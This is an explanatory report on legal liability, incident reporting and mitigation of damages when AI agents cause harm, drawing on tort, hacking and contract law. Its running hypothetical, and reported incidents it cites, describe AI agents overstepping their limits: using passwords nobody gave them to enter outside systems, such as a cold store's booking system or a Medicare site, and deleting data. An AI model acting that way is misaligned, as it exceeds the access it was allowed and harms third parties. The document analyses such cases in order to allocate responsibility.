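Hiding an incident from investigators can have much worse consequences than reporting it. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber passengers and drivers while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach at the company. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, concealed the theft and arranged for the company to pay the hackers $100,000. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025.

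### From warnings to leniency

In November the administration turned to encouraging companies to report. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent, says the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report. The Reuters account in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), is narrower and more reliable. At its 12 November meeting, the task force discussed ways to let critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. It separately discussed national reporting standards for AI developers.

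A White House memo dated 7 December told agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity incidents and encourage companies to share information voluntarily (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies are also to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring, including for incidents that companies have no duty to disclose (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*). Companies must still fix the vulnerabilities they report. The agencies have 12 months to do this work, but that period is not a temporary amnesty for companies.

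The memo does not protect anyone yet. An agency may decide not to impose its own penalties, but it can't cancel Tarn's negligence claim or stop California from suing. The memo also concerns cybersecurity, so it may not cover a false tip or a visa application that an agent submitted through a public form.

An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, already protects companies that share information about digital threats with the government. It is due to expire in December 2026, and 35 industry groups have asked Congress to extend its liability protection, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*. Even if Congress agrees, the law covers only the sharing of information, not the conduct that caused the damage. Hallam could safely warn the government about a weakness in Tarn's login page and still be liable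 for what its agent did there.

This leniency is in some tension with the rest of the administration's policy. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. That approach can be compatible with waiving a fine in return for a report, as long as the company remains liable for the damage.

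### What GovAI recommends

In September 2026 the think tank GovAI published a brief by Zaheed Kara on how to improve incident reporting by frontier AI developers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
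4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would fill gaps that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. The third would matter most after a company has reported an incident. GovAI observes that the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers, so other companies can repeat a mistake that regulators already know about.

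Better tracing and preserved records would make incidents harder to hide. They would also directly help victims such as Tarn, which might otherwise see only a login with a valid password. But none of the seven recommendations requires a developer to notify the organisation its agent damaged, so a regulator might receive a thorough report about Tarn while Tarn still didn't know what had happened to its bookings.

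### The case for and against safe harbours

A safe harbour reduces or removes penalties for a party that reports promptly or follows set practices. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that regulation could include a safe harbour to overcome developers' reluctance to disclose information that increases their legal exposure. It also suggests that developers in a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith.

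The argument is strongest where the authorities are unlikely to find an incident themselves. Suppose Hallam owes Tarn £100,000 in compensation and faces a £100,000 fine. If it reports the incident, it pays £200,000. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless somebody finds out, in which case it pays the £200,000 plus a penalty for concealment. With a 10% chance of discovery, that penalty would have to be £1.8 million before silence cost as much, on average, as reporting.

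| | 10% chance of discovery | 50% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting company pays the fine and compensation | £1.8 million | £200,000 |
| Reporting company pays only compensation | £800,000 | No extra penalty needed |

A safe harbour from the fine more than halves the necessary penalty, but raising the chance of discovery to 50% reduces it much further. GovAI's proposals on tracing agents and preserving data may therefore encourage honest reporting more than its safe harbour does. Companies don't decide solely on expected cost. OpenAI, for example, told Services Australia about a break-in that the agency might never have discovered. But a small deployer with little money and no public reputation to protect may well stay silent.

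Safe harbours also have drawbacks. A company that expects forgiveness may be less careful with its agents. It could also send a vague report early to obtain protection and hold back the details. The most serious objection is that protecting Hallam from damages claims would leave Tarn uncompensated in order to encourage Hallam to report candidly. Tarn did not choose the agent and had no say in how Hallam used it.

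Lawmakers can limit the use of a company's report against it without shielding the conduct it describes. Once CIRCIA's reporting rule takes effect, plaintiffs will not be able to use a company's report under it as evidence, though they can still obtain the underlying logs. German law similarly prevents authorities from using a GDPR breach notice to fine the company that sent it, unless the company consents.

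Near misses are easier to report because nobody needs compensation. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation. A pilot who reports an unintentional rule violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the scheme excludes accidents and crimes. NASA removes identifying details before sharing reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats whether reports go to a regulator or a non-regulatory agency as an important design choice. A developer might be more willing to report an agent's failed break-in to a body like NASA than to the FTC.

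Companies with the most to hide have the least reason to report voluntarily, so voluntary reporting cannot replace a duty to report. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* therefore proposes a system that includes mandatory reports to an independent body.

American competition law offers a useful model for incidents that do cause harm. The first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can avoid criminal prosecution, but it must compensate its victims. If it cooperates with them, a court can limit their damages to the actual loss rather than three times that. A similar rule for AI agents could waive the fine for a company that reports promptly, preserves its logs and tells the affected third party directly. The third party would keep its claim for its actual loss. Hallam would then have a reason to call Tarn on Monday morning, and Tarn could still claim its £100,000.

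## The duty of whoever caused the damage to stop it and warn

Tort law may already require Hallam Freight to call Tarn Cold Storage on Monday morning, even without a waived fine as an incentive. In the United States and England, someone who creates a danger generally has to take reasonable care to stop it from doing harm, which can include warning a stranger. This duty is fairly well established when the danger threatens people or goods, but much weaker when the stranger loses only data or money, as Tarn did.

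### Why a bystander may stay silent

Tort law imposes no general duty to rescue. The American Law Institute summarises the common law in Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Under section 314 of the second *Restatement of Torts* (1965), knowing that someone needs help "does not of itself impose" a duty to give it. *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) quotes a well-known textbook example in which an expert swimmer with a boat and a rope is free to sit on the dock, smoke a cigarette and watch a man drown.

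English law is similar. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), police put up a warning sign after an accident on an icy road, then took it down and left. A driver died there soon afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the police owed him no duty, because they had left the road no more dangerous than they found it.

A security researcher who comes across Tarn's customer list online can therefore close the page and tell nobody. Hallam is in a different position because its own agent put the list there.

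### Dangers of one's own making

Section 321 of the second Restatement applies to a person who does something and later "realizes or should realize" that it has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm. That person must take reasonable care "to prevent the risk from taking effect", even if the original act was blameless. Section 322, which is narrower, requires someone who has caused another person bodily harm and left them helpless to take reasonable care to prevent "further harm".

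Section 39 of the third Restatement (2012) is the modern version of this duty. It applies when earlier conduct, wrongful or not, leaves "a continuing risk of physical harm" of a kind "characteristic of the conduct". Whoever created the risk then has "a duty to exercise reasonable care to prevent or minimize the harm".

A review on the legal site Jotwell adapts an example from the first Restatement. A man lends his neighbour a car on Friday afternoon, believing it is safe to drive. That evening his wife mentions that the brakes felt sluggish, but he doesn't warn the neighbour, who crashes on Saturday. The man did nothing wrong by lending the car, but he can be liable for keeping quiet. Hallam could be in much the same position if it was reasonable to give the agent its task on Friday and the trouble became apparent later.

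The word "characteristic" limits the rule in section 39, so a man who takes a friend to a basketball game has no duty to help when the friend slips on the stairs. Hallam might argue that breaking into a warehouse's computer is just as remote from tidying a schedule. Tarn would reply that Hallam gave an agent a browser and access to an inbox full of passwords, and that unauthorised logins are a typical risk of doing so. Tarn's argument is stronger, given the incidents of 2026.

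Courts rarely use the rule. Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal (2025), in *The Paradox of Continuing Risk*, count 31 American jurisdictions that have adopted it, but find that courts often don't mention it in cases where it would apply. According to Jotwell, only Texas and West Virginia cite it frequently, and every other jurisdiction has fewer than ten cases relying on it. One possible reason is that lawyers and judges don't know about it.

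Some courts reach the same result without relying on section 321. In *Domagala v. Rolland* (2011), an attachment fell off a small loading machine and cut off three of a man's toes. Minnesota's highest court declined to adopt section 321 but held that ordinary care could still require the machine's operator to give a warning (Midpage, *Domagala v. Rolland*). The duty arose because the operator had himself created a foreseeable risk, as Steenson's *The Domagala Dilemma* (2013) explains.

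Tarn would have a harder time in Arizona. In *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018), the Arizona Supreme Court rejected the Third Restatement's approach and required plaintiffs to base a duty on a recognised relationship or on public policy, which comes mainly from statutes. Tarn has no relationship with Hallam, so it would probably need a statute.

The best-known English case on dangers of one's own making is a criminal case, *R v Miller* (1983). A squatter fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. Although he had started the fire by accident, the House of Lords upheld his arson conviction because he had created a danger and then done nothing about it. English civil courts similarly distinguish between making things worse and failing to help. In *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019), the Supreme Court recognised that a person may also have to protect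 others from a danger over which he has "a special level of control". A deployer that can switch off its agent fits that description well.

### An agent left running

Suppose Hallam gets an alert at 09:00 on Saturday that its agent has used a password nobody gave it, and lets the agent carry on. Under the third Restatement's commentary, which Abraham and Kendrick quote, the test is whether "the actor's entire conduct created a risk of harm". Hallam's conduct includes running the agent, so letting it continue is more than a mere failure to act, just as a driver who fails to brake is liable because he was driving. The older wording of section 302 of the second Restatement, reproduced in Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020), suits agents even better because it covers risks from "the continuous operation of a force started or continued by the act".

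Suppose Hallam switches the agent off at 09:05, but the customer list is still online and the bookings are still missing. The commentary treats section 39 as the rule for cases like this, where the risky conduct has ended but the risk continues. Hallam's duty to stop the agent would then come from ordinary negligence law, while its duty to warn Tarn would depend on section 39, which many courts overlook.

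Abraham and Kendrick think this distinction makes no sense. They point out that a power company has an ordinary duty of care when the insulation on its cables wears out, even though it has done nothing new. If they are right, running an agent and dealing with the aftermath are part of a single course of conduct. That is the better approach for agents, because otherwise a deployer could weaken its duty to warn by shutting the agent down.

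A deployer that starts to help must use reasonable care, and it must not carelessly stop others from helping. Courts developed the second rule in cases such as one in which a railway ran over a fire hose. A modern equivalent might be Hallam telling its hosting company not to contact Tarn.

### How much checking is reasonable

A duty of care requires only reasonable precautions. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A precaution is required when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

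The case was about a lack of supervision. A barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York Harbor, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in its hull. The attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he would have noticed the leak, and nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat. Hand's court made the barge's owner bear part of the loss.

For Hallam, the equivalent precaution is reading the agent's log on Saturday morning, which takes half an hour and costs £25. Suppose that if nobody notices the problem until Monday, Tarn loses £100,000 in refunds, lost fees and staff time, and a dairy loses £20,000 of food. A call on Saturday would save all the food and reduce Tarn's loss to £30,000, preventing £90,000 of losses in total. If the check would catch an incident on one weekend in 1,000, it saves an average of £90 per weekend. That is more than the £25 it costs, so a reasonable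 business would check the log.

The formula applies to each extra precaution separately. If another check at midnight on Friday cost £40 and would save Tarn a further £20,000, but its average benefit was only £20, Hallam could skip it.

The probability is uncertain because nobody has reliable failure rates for agents. But Hallam doesn't need an exact figure here, since the Saturday check is worth making unless such incidents happen less than once in 3,600 weekends, or about 69 years.

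An alert makes it much more likely that the agent is causing damage. If one alert in ten is genuine, reading the log on Saturday is worth £9,000 on average, and suspending the agent until Monday may well be reasonable. The same reasoning counts against OpenAI's decision to continue its hacking test after the alert of 27 June 2026, although pausing a test is expensive.

Once Hallam knows what happened, the burden of warning Tarn is one telephone call. A court would almost certainly not count the risk that the call leads to a lawsuit as part of that burden, because paying for harm Hallam caused is not a cost of giving the warning.

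English judges seldom use the formula, but they weigh the same things. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), a ship's crew let oil leak into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire. The risk of fire was small, but the Privy Council found the ship's operators liable because stopping the leak would have been easy and cost nothing.

### Lost money and deleted data

All this assumes that Tarn's losses are legally recoverable. Courts often refuse to compensate pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

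*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) is the standard English example. Contractors carelessly cut the electricity cable to a steelworks. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit on that metal. It could not recover £1,767 for the other batches it would have made while the power was off.

On that reasoning, the dairy can sue Hallam for its spoiled food, but Tarn gets nothing for its refunds and lost fees. According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement applied essentially the same negligence analysis to physical and economic loss. But CMS's *UKJT consultation* adds that a claim for pure economic loss generally requires a "special relationship" in which the defendant assumed responsibility, and Hallam had never dealt with Tarn.

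American courts usually reach the same result. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court refused compensation to businesses that had lost customers during a months-long leak near Los Angeles. New Jersey allows some of these claims. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), its highest court let an airline claim for business it lost when a chemical leak forced it to leave its terminal, because the defendant could have foreseen harm to that particular airline.

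The rule exists mainly to prevent one careless act from creating liability to an unlimited number of people. That reason is weak once Hallam has read the log, which identifies Tarn and lists the deleted bookings. A court could allow Tarn's claim without also allowing claims from everyone whose lunch was delivered late. But English judges in particular have long applied the rule even to obvious victims, including the steelworks, so Tarn shouldn't count on succeeding.

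Excluding economic loss also affects how much checking Hallam has to do, if a court leaves that loss out of Hand's formula:

| When Hallam reads the log | Average saving, all losses | Average saving, food only | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an ordinary Saturday | £90 | £20 | £25 |
| After an alert, if one in ten is genuine | £9,000 | £2,000 | £25 |

If only the food counts, the routine check is no longer worth making. The check after an alert is easily worth making on either basis, so the duty to follow up a warning sign is much firmer than the duty to look for one.

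Tarn could avoid the economic loss rule by showing that deleting its bookings damaged its property. This is difficult in England, where the Court of Appeal held in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014) that a database is not a physical thing that anyone can possess. A 2025 statute allows property rights in some digital assets that fit neither of the traditional categories of personal property, but leaves the courts to decide which assets qualify.

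Tarn might argue instead that the deletion physically altered a disk. The Court of Appeal accepted a similar argument in *R v Whiteley* (1991), a criminal case against a hacker, although Parliament had by then changed the law for later offences. But Tarn's booking system is online and probably runs on a hosting company's disks, and a claimant in negligence generally has to own or possess the damaged thing. Tarn might therefore have a better claim if it kept the bookings on a computer in the warehouse, and that difference is hard to justify.

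American law is divided on how to treat data. New York's highest court held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) that a person can sue for conversion, the civil counterpart of theft, over electronic records. But conversion requires an intentional act, and nobody at Hallam meant to touch Tarn's records. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), an insurance dispute, a federal appeals court held that data is not tangible property. The third Restatement defines physical harm as harm to people, land or tangible property, so section 39 may not cover the deleted bookings.

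### Foreseeability and the taskforce's statement

The dispute over whether an agent's unplanned acts are foreseeable matters less for the duty to stop and warn. Hallam might not have foreseen on Friday that the agent would find Tarn's password, but after Saturday's alert, Hallam only had to read what the agent had done.

Foreseeability doesn't help a court decide who should have acted. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that the general risk of agents going wrong may be foreseeable enough to create a duty of care, but objects that this leaves the harder problem of dividing fault between the parties. He would use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from its authorised task. A court could also use the log to find who received the first warning, which may matter more for the duty to limit harm.

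The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement is not binding, but Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expects it to be highly influential. The taskforce thought liability for autonomous acts would depend partly on "the degree of supervision that is exercised or should have been exercised". Ignoring an alert would therefore count against Hallam, and having no alerts might too.

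The statement also covers misuse by criminals. A developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for it unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or that party could have prevented the misuse and should have done so. The taskforce compared developers with knife manufacturers, who know that some customers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* questions the comparison because misuse of an AI model can do far more widespread damage.

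A developer might also be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it releases a system without suitable safeguards, knowing that misuse could cause certain harms. The taskforce considered this "not impossible" but likely to be rare. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal allowed such a claim to proceed against a shipbroker that had sold a ship for scrap, knowing that it would probably end up in Bangladesh's dangerous breaking yards. The claimant had to overcome the fact that others ran the yards, but Tarn doesn't have this problem because no other person's decision came between Hallam's agent and the damage.

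The taskforce thought a developer that had issued updates to address risks might be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman notes that this could discourage Corvid from fixing its agent, but expects the pressure to fix it to be stronger. Withholding an update makes further losses more likely, and could itself be negligent if Corvid owes a duty anyway.

One of the drafters told the Law Gazette that the consultation had raised the problem of "liability gaps", including harm from a perfectly reasonable deployment. In that case, according to the statement as quoted by Freshfields, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which would be on Tarn. A duty to limit harm would narrow this gap, because Hallam could be liable for failing to act on Saturday even if it did nothing wrong on Friday.

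### Proving that a warning would have helped

A claim based only on the failure to warn covers only the loss a warning would have prevented. If Hallam's fault began on Saturday morning, Tarn can claim at most £70,000 of its £100,000, even if a court allows claims for economic loss. Tort law also does not compensate for delay alone. OpenAI waited at least 29 days before telling Services Australia about the Medicare break-in, but unless someone else used the flaw in that time, the delay may have caused very little loss to sue over.

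English courts usually apply the "but for" test, which asks whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's fault. Tarn therefore has to prove that it would probably have acted on a warning. Hallam could point to the email about the Medicare break-in, which went unread for almost 36 hours, and argue that a message on Saturday would also have gone unread until Monday. Tarn might answer that a cold store has staff on duty all weekend and that Hallam could have telephoned.

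The standard of proof makes this an all-or-nothing question. If the judge thinks it 60% likely that Tarn would have restored its bookings by Sunday, Tarn has proved that a warning would have prevented the loss. If the judge thinks it only 40% likely, Tarn has not proved this and recovers none of that loss.

The taskforce thought that if a defendant's failure to keep records caused the uncertainty, a court might draw inferences in the claimant's favour or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Missing logs could therefore decide the case. Data protection regulators recommend strict deletion schedules, but Hallam should suspend them for the relevant logs once it knows about an incident.

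The final statement also covers cases where several parties were at fault. Suppose Corvid sent its alert to an old address and Hallam had nobody on duty to read it. Each could argue that its mistake made no difference. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a court may instead ask whether each breach "materially contributed to the damage". English courts have used this approach mainly for industrial disease and medical negligence, but the taskforce saw no reason in principle not to apply it to AI.

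In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), where several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, the claimants only had to show that each employer had materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman notes that courts have not extended this more lenient rule beyond personal injury, so it would probably not help Tarn.

### Why hacking law does not fill the gap

If a person at Hallam had logged in to Tarn's system and deleted the bookings, it would be a plain case of hacking. Tarn could also sue that person under the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A victim with losses of at least $5,000 in a year can claim the cost of investigating the incident and restoring data, and revenue lost because of an interruption in service. Tarn could therefore recover much of what the economic loss rule denies it.

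But the Act applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or intentionally damages one. Dana meant to remove duplicates from Hallam's own schedule. The agent cannot have legal intent, and negligence by Hallam is not enough. Tarn could not easily use the Act against Corvid either, because the Act bars civil claims for negligent software design.

England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar limit. The basic offence requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers reckless damage, but the person must still know that the act causing it is unauthorised. Australia's federal offence of accessing restricted data also requires intention and knowledge. Nothing made public so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant its agent to enter the Medicare site.

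*The AI Criminal Mastermind* uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a user gives an agent a lawful goal, the agent commits what would otherwise be a crime, and nobody has the necessary guilty mind. It proposes making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge.

These statutes may still give Hallam a reason to stop the agent. If someone at Hallam sees that the agent is inside Tarn's system and deliberately lets it continue, a prosecutor could argue that Hallam has both knowledge and intent. But the offences concern access and damage, so staying silent after the agent has finished is not an offence under these statutes. The statutes may also discourage checking, because a manager who doesn't read the log won't gain the knowledge that a prosecutor would have to prove.

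## The injured party's duty to limit its own loss

Once Tarn Cold Storage learns that its bookings have gone, it can't leave its loading bays in disorder for a month and recover the whole loss from Hallam Freight. Under the duty to mitigate, also called the rule of avoidable consequences, Tarn bears any loss it could reasonably have avoided. The duty applies in both contract and tort, so it covers a company whose software supplier wiped its data as well as one like Tarn, which has no contract with Hallam.

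### A limit on damages, not a duty

Calling this a "duty" is misleading because nobody can enforce it. Reed Smith (2015) explains in a note on English contract law that courts calculate damages as if the injured party had acted reasonably. In *Darbishire v Warran* (1963), a man had his damaged car repaired for more than twice the price of a similar one. The legal research company Alexi quotes Lord Justice Pearson as saying that an owner who prefers the more expensive method is "at liberty" to use it. However, the owner can't charge the extra cost to the driver who hit him.

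In American contract law, the rule appears in section 350 of the second Restatement of Contracts. It denies compensation for any loss that the victim could have avoided "without undue risk, burden or humiliation", as quoted in *Section 4.9 Avoidable Consequences* (2016), part of a Missouri contracts handbook. Section 918 of the second Restatement of Torts similarly excludes harm that the victim could have avoided by reasonable effort or expenditure "after the commission of the tort".

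Article 77 of the UN convention on international sales requires a party relying on a breach to take reasonable measures to mitigate its loss. If it doesn't, the party in breach can claim a reduction in damages equal to the loss that should have been avoided. The convention covers sales of goods, and most businesses get their agents as an online service, so Article 77 will seldom apply to agents. It could apply to the sale of a machine with an agent installed, though not automatically for British companies, because the UK has never joined the convention.

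### What the injured party can recover

The rule has three parts:

- The injured party cannot recover loss that it could reasonably have avoided.
- It can recover the reasonable cost of trying to avoid loss, even if the attempt fails.
- It cannot recover loss that it did avoid.

Suppose a court lets Tarn claim its financial losses, and Tarn spends £2,000 on temporary staff who call customers and rebuild the schedule. Tarn can claim the £2,000 even if half the customers don't answer. If its system has already resold some of the deleted slots for £5,000, Tarn must deduct that income from its claim.

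The leading English case is *British Westinghouse* (1912). *British Westinghouse revisited* (Dyson, 2012) reconstructs it from the original court papers. British Westinghouse supplied eight steam turbines to power what are now the Circle and District lines of the London Underground. In tests, the turbines used 14–24% more steam than the company had guaranteed, so they needed more coal. The railway company replaced them for £78,226 and claimed that sum as damages.

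The replacements were far better than even the promised turbines would have been. They saved about £20,000 more coal a year, which covered their price within four years. The House of Lords held that the railway company had to set these savings against the price of the replacements, so it could not recover that price. British Westinghouse did not dispute that it owed damages for the extra coal burned before the replacements arrived.

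Lawyers usually cite the case for the rule that an injured party can't recover a loss it avoided, even if it did more than the law expected. Dyson thinks this is a misreading. Keeping the old turbines for their full working life would have wasted an estimated £237,728 of coal, so any sensible company would have replaced them. If he is right, the case doesn't settle who benefits when a victim makes an exceptional effort, for instance when a firm's staff give up their holidays to retype a deleted archive.

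An injured party's gain after a breach does not always reduce its damages. In *The New Flamenco* (2017), a charterer returned a cruise ship two years early, and the owners sold it just before the 2008 financial crisis for about $17 million more than it would have fetched when the charter was due to end. The UK Supreme Court did not deduct this gain from their damages because the breach had not caused it.

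A company that loses its data may also end up with a better system than before. An appeal judge in *British Westinghouse* imagined a traveller whose railway company fails to carry him, and who can get only a first-class seat on another line. He can recover the whole fare, although he travels in greater comfort than he originally paid for. A later decision requires the victim to deduct any real financial advantage from the claim. If the only available replacement for a wiped database is a newer product, the company can probably claim the full price, minus any money the new product saves it.

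### How much effort the law expects

Courts are lenient when they judge whether an injured party did enough to limit its loss. In *Banco de Portugal v Waterlow* (1932), a fraudster had tricked the English printer Waterlow into producing Portuguese banknotes for him. When the Bank of Portugal found out, it withdrew the whole series and exchanged the notes that people brought in, including the unauthorised ones. Waterlow argued that the bank could have limited its loss by refusing those. The House of Lords awarded the bank about £610,000. Lord Macmillan said that a victim's emergency measures "ought not to be weighed in nice scales" at the request of the party that caused the trouble.

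That approach suits damage by agents, because victims have to act before they know what has happened. Suppose Tarn's manager finds a strange login at midnight and shuts down every system, losing a day's trade. The manager later learns that the agent had entered only one of them. If shutting everything down was a reasonable precaution at midnight, Tarn can claim for the lost day.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3931. Mitigation of Damages (Property Damage)* (2024), a model jury instruction, collects similar rulings. A court must judge the victim's efforts by the situation at the time, and the standard is "not as high" as in other areas of law. The wrongdoer cannot object to the victim's choice between two reasonable options.

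Jurors must also consider whether the victim could afford to limit the loss. Similarly, in the English case *Lagden v O'Connor* (2003), the House of Lords let a driver who couldn't pay for a hire car in advance recover the higher price of hiring one on credit. A small business that takes a week to borrow the money for a data recovery specialist would have a good argument that the delay was reasonable.

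The defendant has to prove that the victim did too little to limit the loss. The Ninth Circuit's *5.3 Damages—Mitigation*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, requires the defendant to prove both that the victim failed to make reasonable efforts and how much those efforts would have saved. In one California case, a jury found that the owners could have avoided 25% of the damage to their house, and the court cut $130,000 of repair costs to $97,500.

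The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 358. Mitigation of Damages* (2025), the equivalent instruction for contract claims, quotes the reason for putting the burden of proof on the defendant. The party whose wrong made efforts to limit the loss necessary should carry the risks of those efforts. This helps parties harmed by agents. In the example, Tarn holds most of the evidence of how quickly it could have rebuilt its schedule, so Hallam would have to obtain Tarn's records and probably hire an expert.

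### When the victim should call the intruder

A victim that knows who is behind an intrusion may have to contact them. Crosby's opinion in *Thrifty-Tel, Inc. v. Bezenek* (1996), a California case about teenage hackers, illustrates this.

In November 1991, some boys used a home computer to search for codes that would give them free long-distance calls through Thrifty-Tel, a small telephone company. Thrifty-Tel noticed almost immediately and traced the calls to the Bezenek family's home within weeks. It had their address and telephone numbers but contacted nobody. In February 1992, one of the sons ran a program that made more than 1,300 calls in six or seven hours and tied up so many lines that some customers couldn't get through. The parents first learned of this when Thrifty-Tel sued them on 1 April.

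The father testified that he would have stopped the boys at once, and nobody contradicted him. Justice Crosby asked whether a call or a letter would have been "complex, doubtful, or expensive". The court refused Thrifty-Tel any damages for the February attack. It sent the claim for the November attack back for a new trial because the company had relied on a standard charge for hacking without proving its actual loss.

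The automated attack in February resembles an agent's return to a system it has already entered. If Tarn recognises Hallam's name in its login records on Saturday and does nothing, it may be unable to claim for a second round of deletions on Sunday. But Hallam would have to prove that a call would have helped, which is difficult if nobody at Hallam answers the phone at weekends. A victim often can't tell whose agent it is dealing with. An internet address may lead only to a large cloud company, and a court might reasonably expect the victim to do no more than report the problem to that company.

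### A worked example of late notice

Suppose a company sells meal boxes by subscription and keeps its renewal list with a software supplier. The supplier's AI agent deletes the list. Customers stop getting renewal reminders, and the company loses $20,000 of profit a day, which its managers attribute to the time of year. Restoring the list takes two days and costs $15,000.

The supplier tells the company about the deletion at the end of day 10. The company could restore the list by the end of day 12, but it puts the work off and finishes on day 20. The supplier is liable for the deletion, and no contract term limits what it owes.

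The total loss is 20 × $20,000 + $15,000 = $415,000. If the company had worked promptly, the loss would have been 12 × $20,000 + $15,000 = $255,000, which is the amount it can recover. It must bear the other $160,000 because it wasted eight days.

If the supplier had given notice at the end of day 1 and the company had acted promptly, the total loss would have been 3 × $20,000 + $15,000 = $75,000.

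| Notice | Data restored | Total loss | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 20 | $415,000 | $255,000 |
| Day 10 | Day 12 | $255,000 | $255,000 |
| Day 1 | Day 3 | $75,000 | $75,000 |

The supplier's nine-day delay added $180,000 to the loss, more than the company's own delay did. The supplier has to pay that $180,000, because a victim cannot mitigate damage that it has not been told about and has no good reason to suspect.

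The supplier might argue that the fall in sales gave the company reason to investigate. If a careful business would have found the fault by the end of day 5, the company could have restored the list by day 7, and its claim would shrink to $155,000. The supplier has to prove this, and a court is unlikely to be persuaded if the supplier already knew about the fault and didn't tell the company.

Notice therefore protects the party that gives it. Starting two days after a clear warning, the customer bears any further losses from delay. If a supplier expects its customer to find out eventually, each day of silence costs the supplier $20,000. A supplier that thinks nobody will ever trace the loss to its agent doesn't have this incentive to give notice, so the rule can't replace a legal duty to notify.

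The warning also has to be specific enough to act on. An email saying that an "incident" may have affected some customers would give the company no reason to check its renewal list. Since courts judge the victim by what it knew at the time, the company could argue that its two days began only when the supplier said what the agent had deleted.

The supplier might owe even more for deliberate silence if the company can sue in tort. Section 918 makes an exception to the mitigation rule when the wrongdoer intended the harm, or knew of it and recklessly disregarded it. The victim then loses damages only if it knew of the danger and "intentionally or heedlessly" failed to protect itself. If the supplier had known since day 2, the company might recover all $415,000 even if it bungled the restoration, but not if it didn't bother to start. Some courts may not apply this exception. The California instruction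 quotes a decision that applies the ordinary mitigation rule to wilful torts as well as negligent ones.

### Missing backups and comparative fault

Nothing the company did before the deletion counts as a failure to mitigate. California courts treat carelessness before an injury as contributory negligence, and only carelessness after it as a failure to mitigate. If a business was careless in keeping no backup, that carelessness came before the agent did any damage, so it would be contributory negligence.

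Most American states follow comparative fault, which reduces damages for a victim's earlier carelessness by the victim's share of the blame. A victim with a $100,000 loss and 20% of the fault recovers $80,000. Many of these states bar the claim once the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%. A few states, such as Maryland, keep the older rule under which a victim who is even 1% at fault generally recovers nothing.

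A backup, like a seat belt, reduces the harm from an accident without preventing the accident itself. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), the English Court of Appeal suggested cutting a driver's damages by 25% if a seat belt would have prevented the injuries altogether and by 15% if it would have made them much less severe. American states differ on seat belts, and some don't let the jury hear that the driver wasn't wearing one. In a negligence claim, an English court could similarly reduce damages if the injured party had no backup. It often couldn't do so in a contract claim, because English law doesn't reduce damages for the victim's own carelessness if the defendant broke a promise that didn't depend on taking care.

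The EU's Product Liability Directive allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was partly at fault. According to its introductory text, deleted data may cause no financial loss if the owner can recover it for free, for example from a backup. Someone who still has the deleted photographs on another device would therefore have little to claim for.

#### Whether avoidable loss should be shared

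Under the mitigation rule, the meal-box company bears the whole $160,000 it could have avoided. If a jury instead divided that loss equally based on fault, the company would recover another $80,000, for a total of $335,000.

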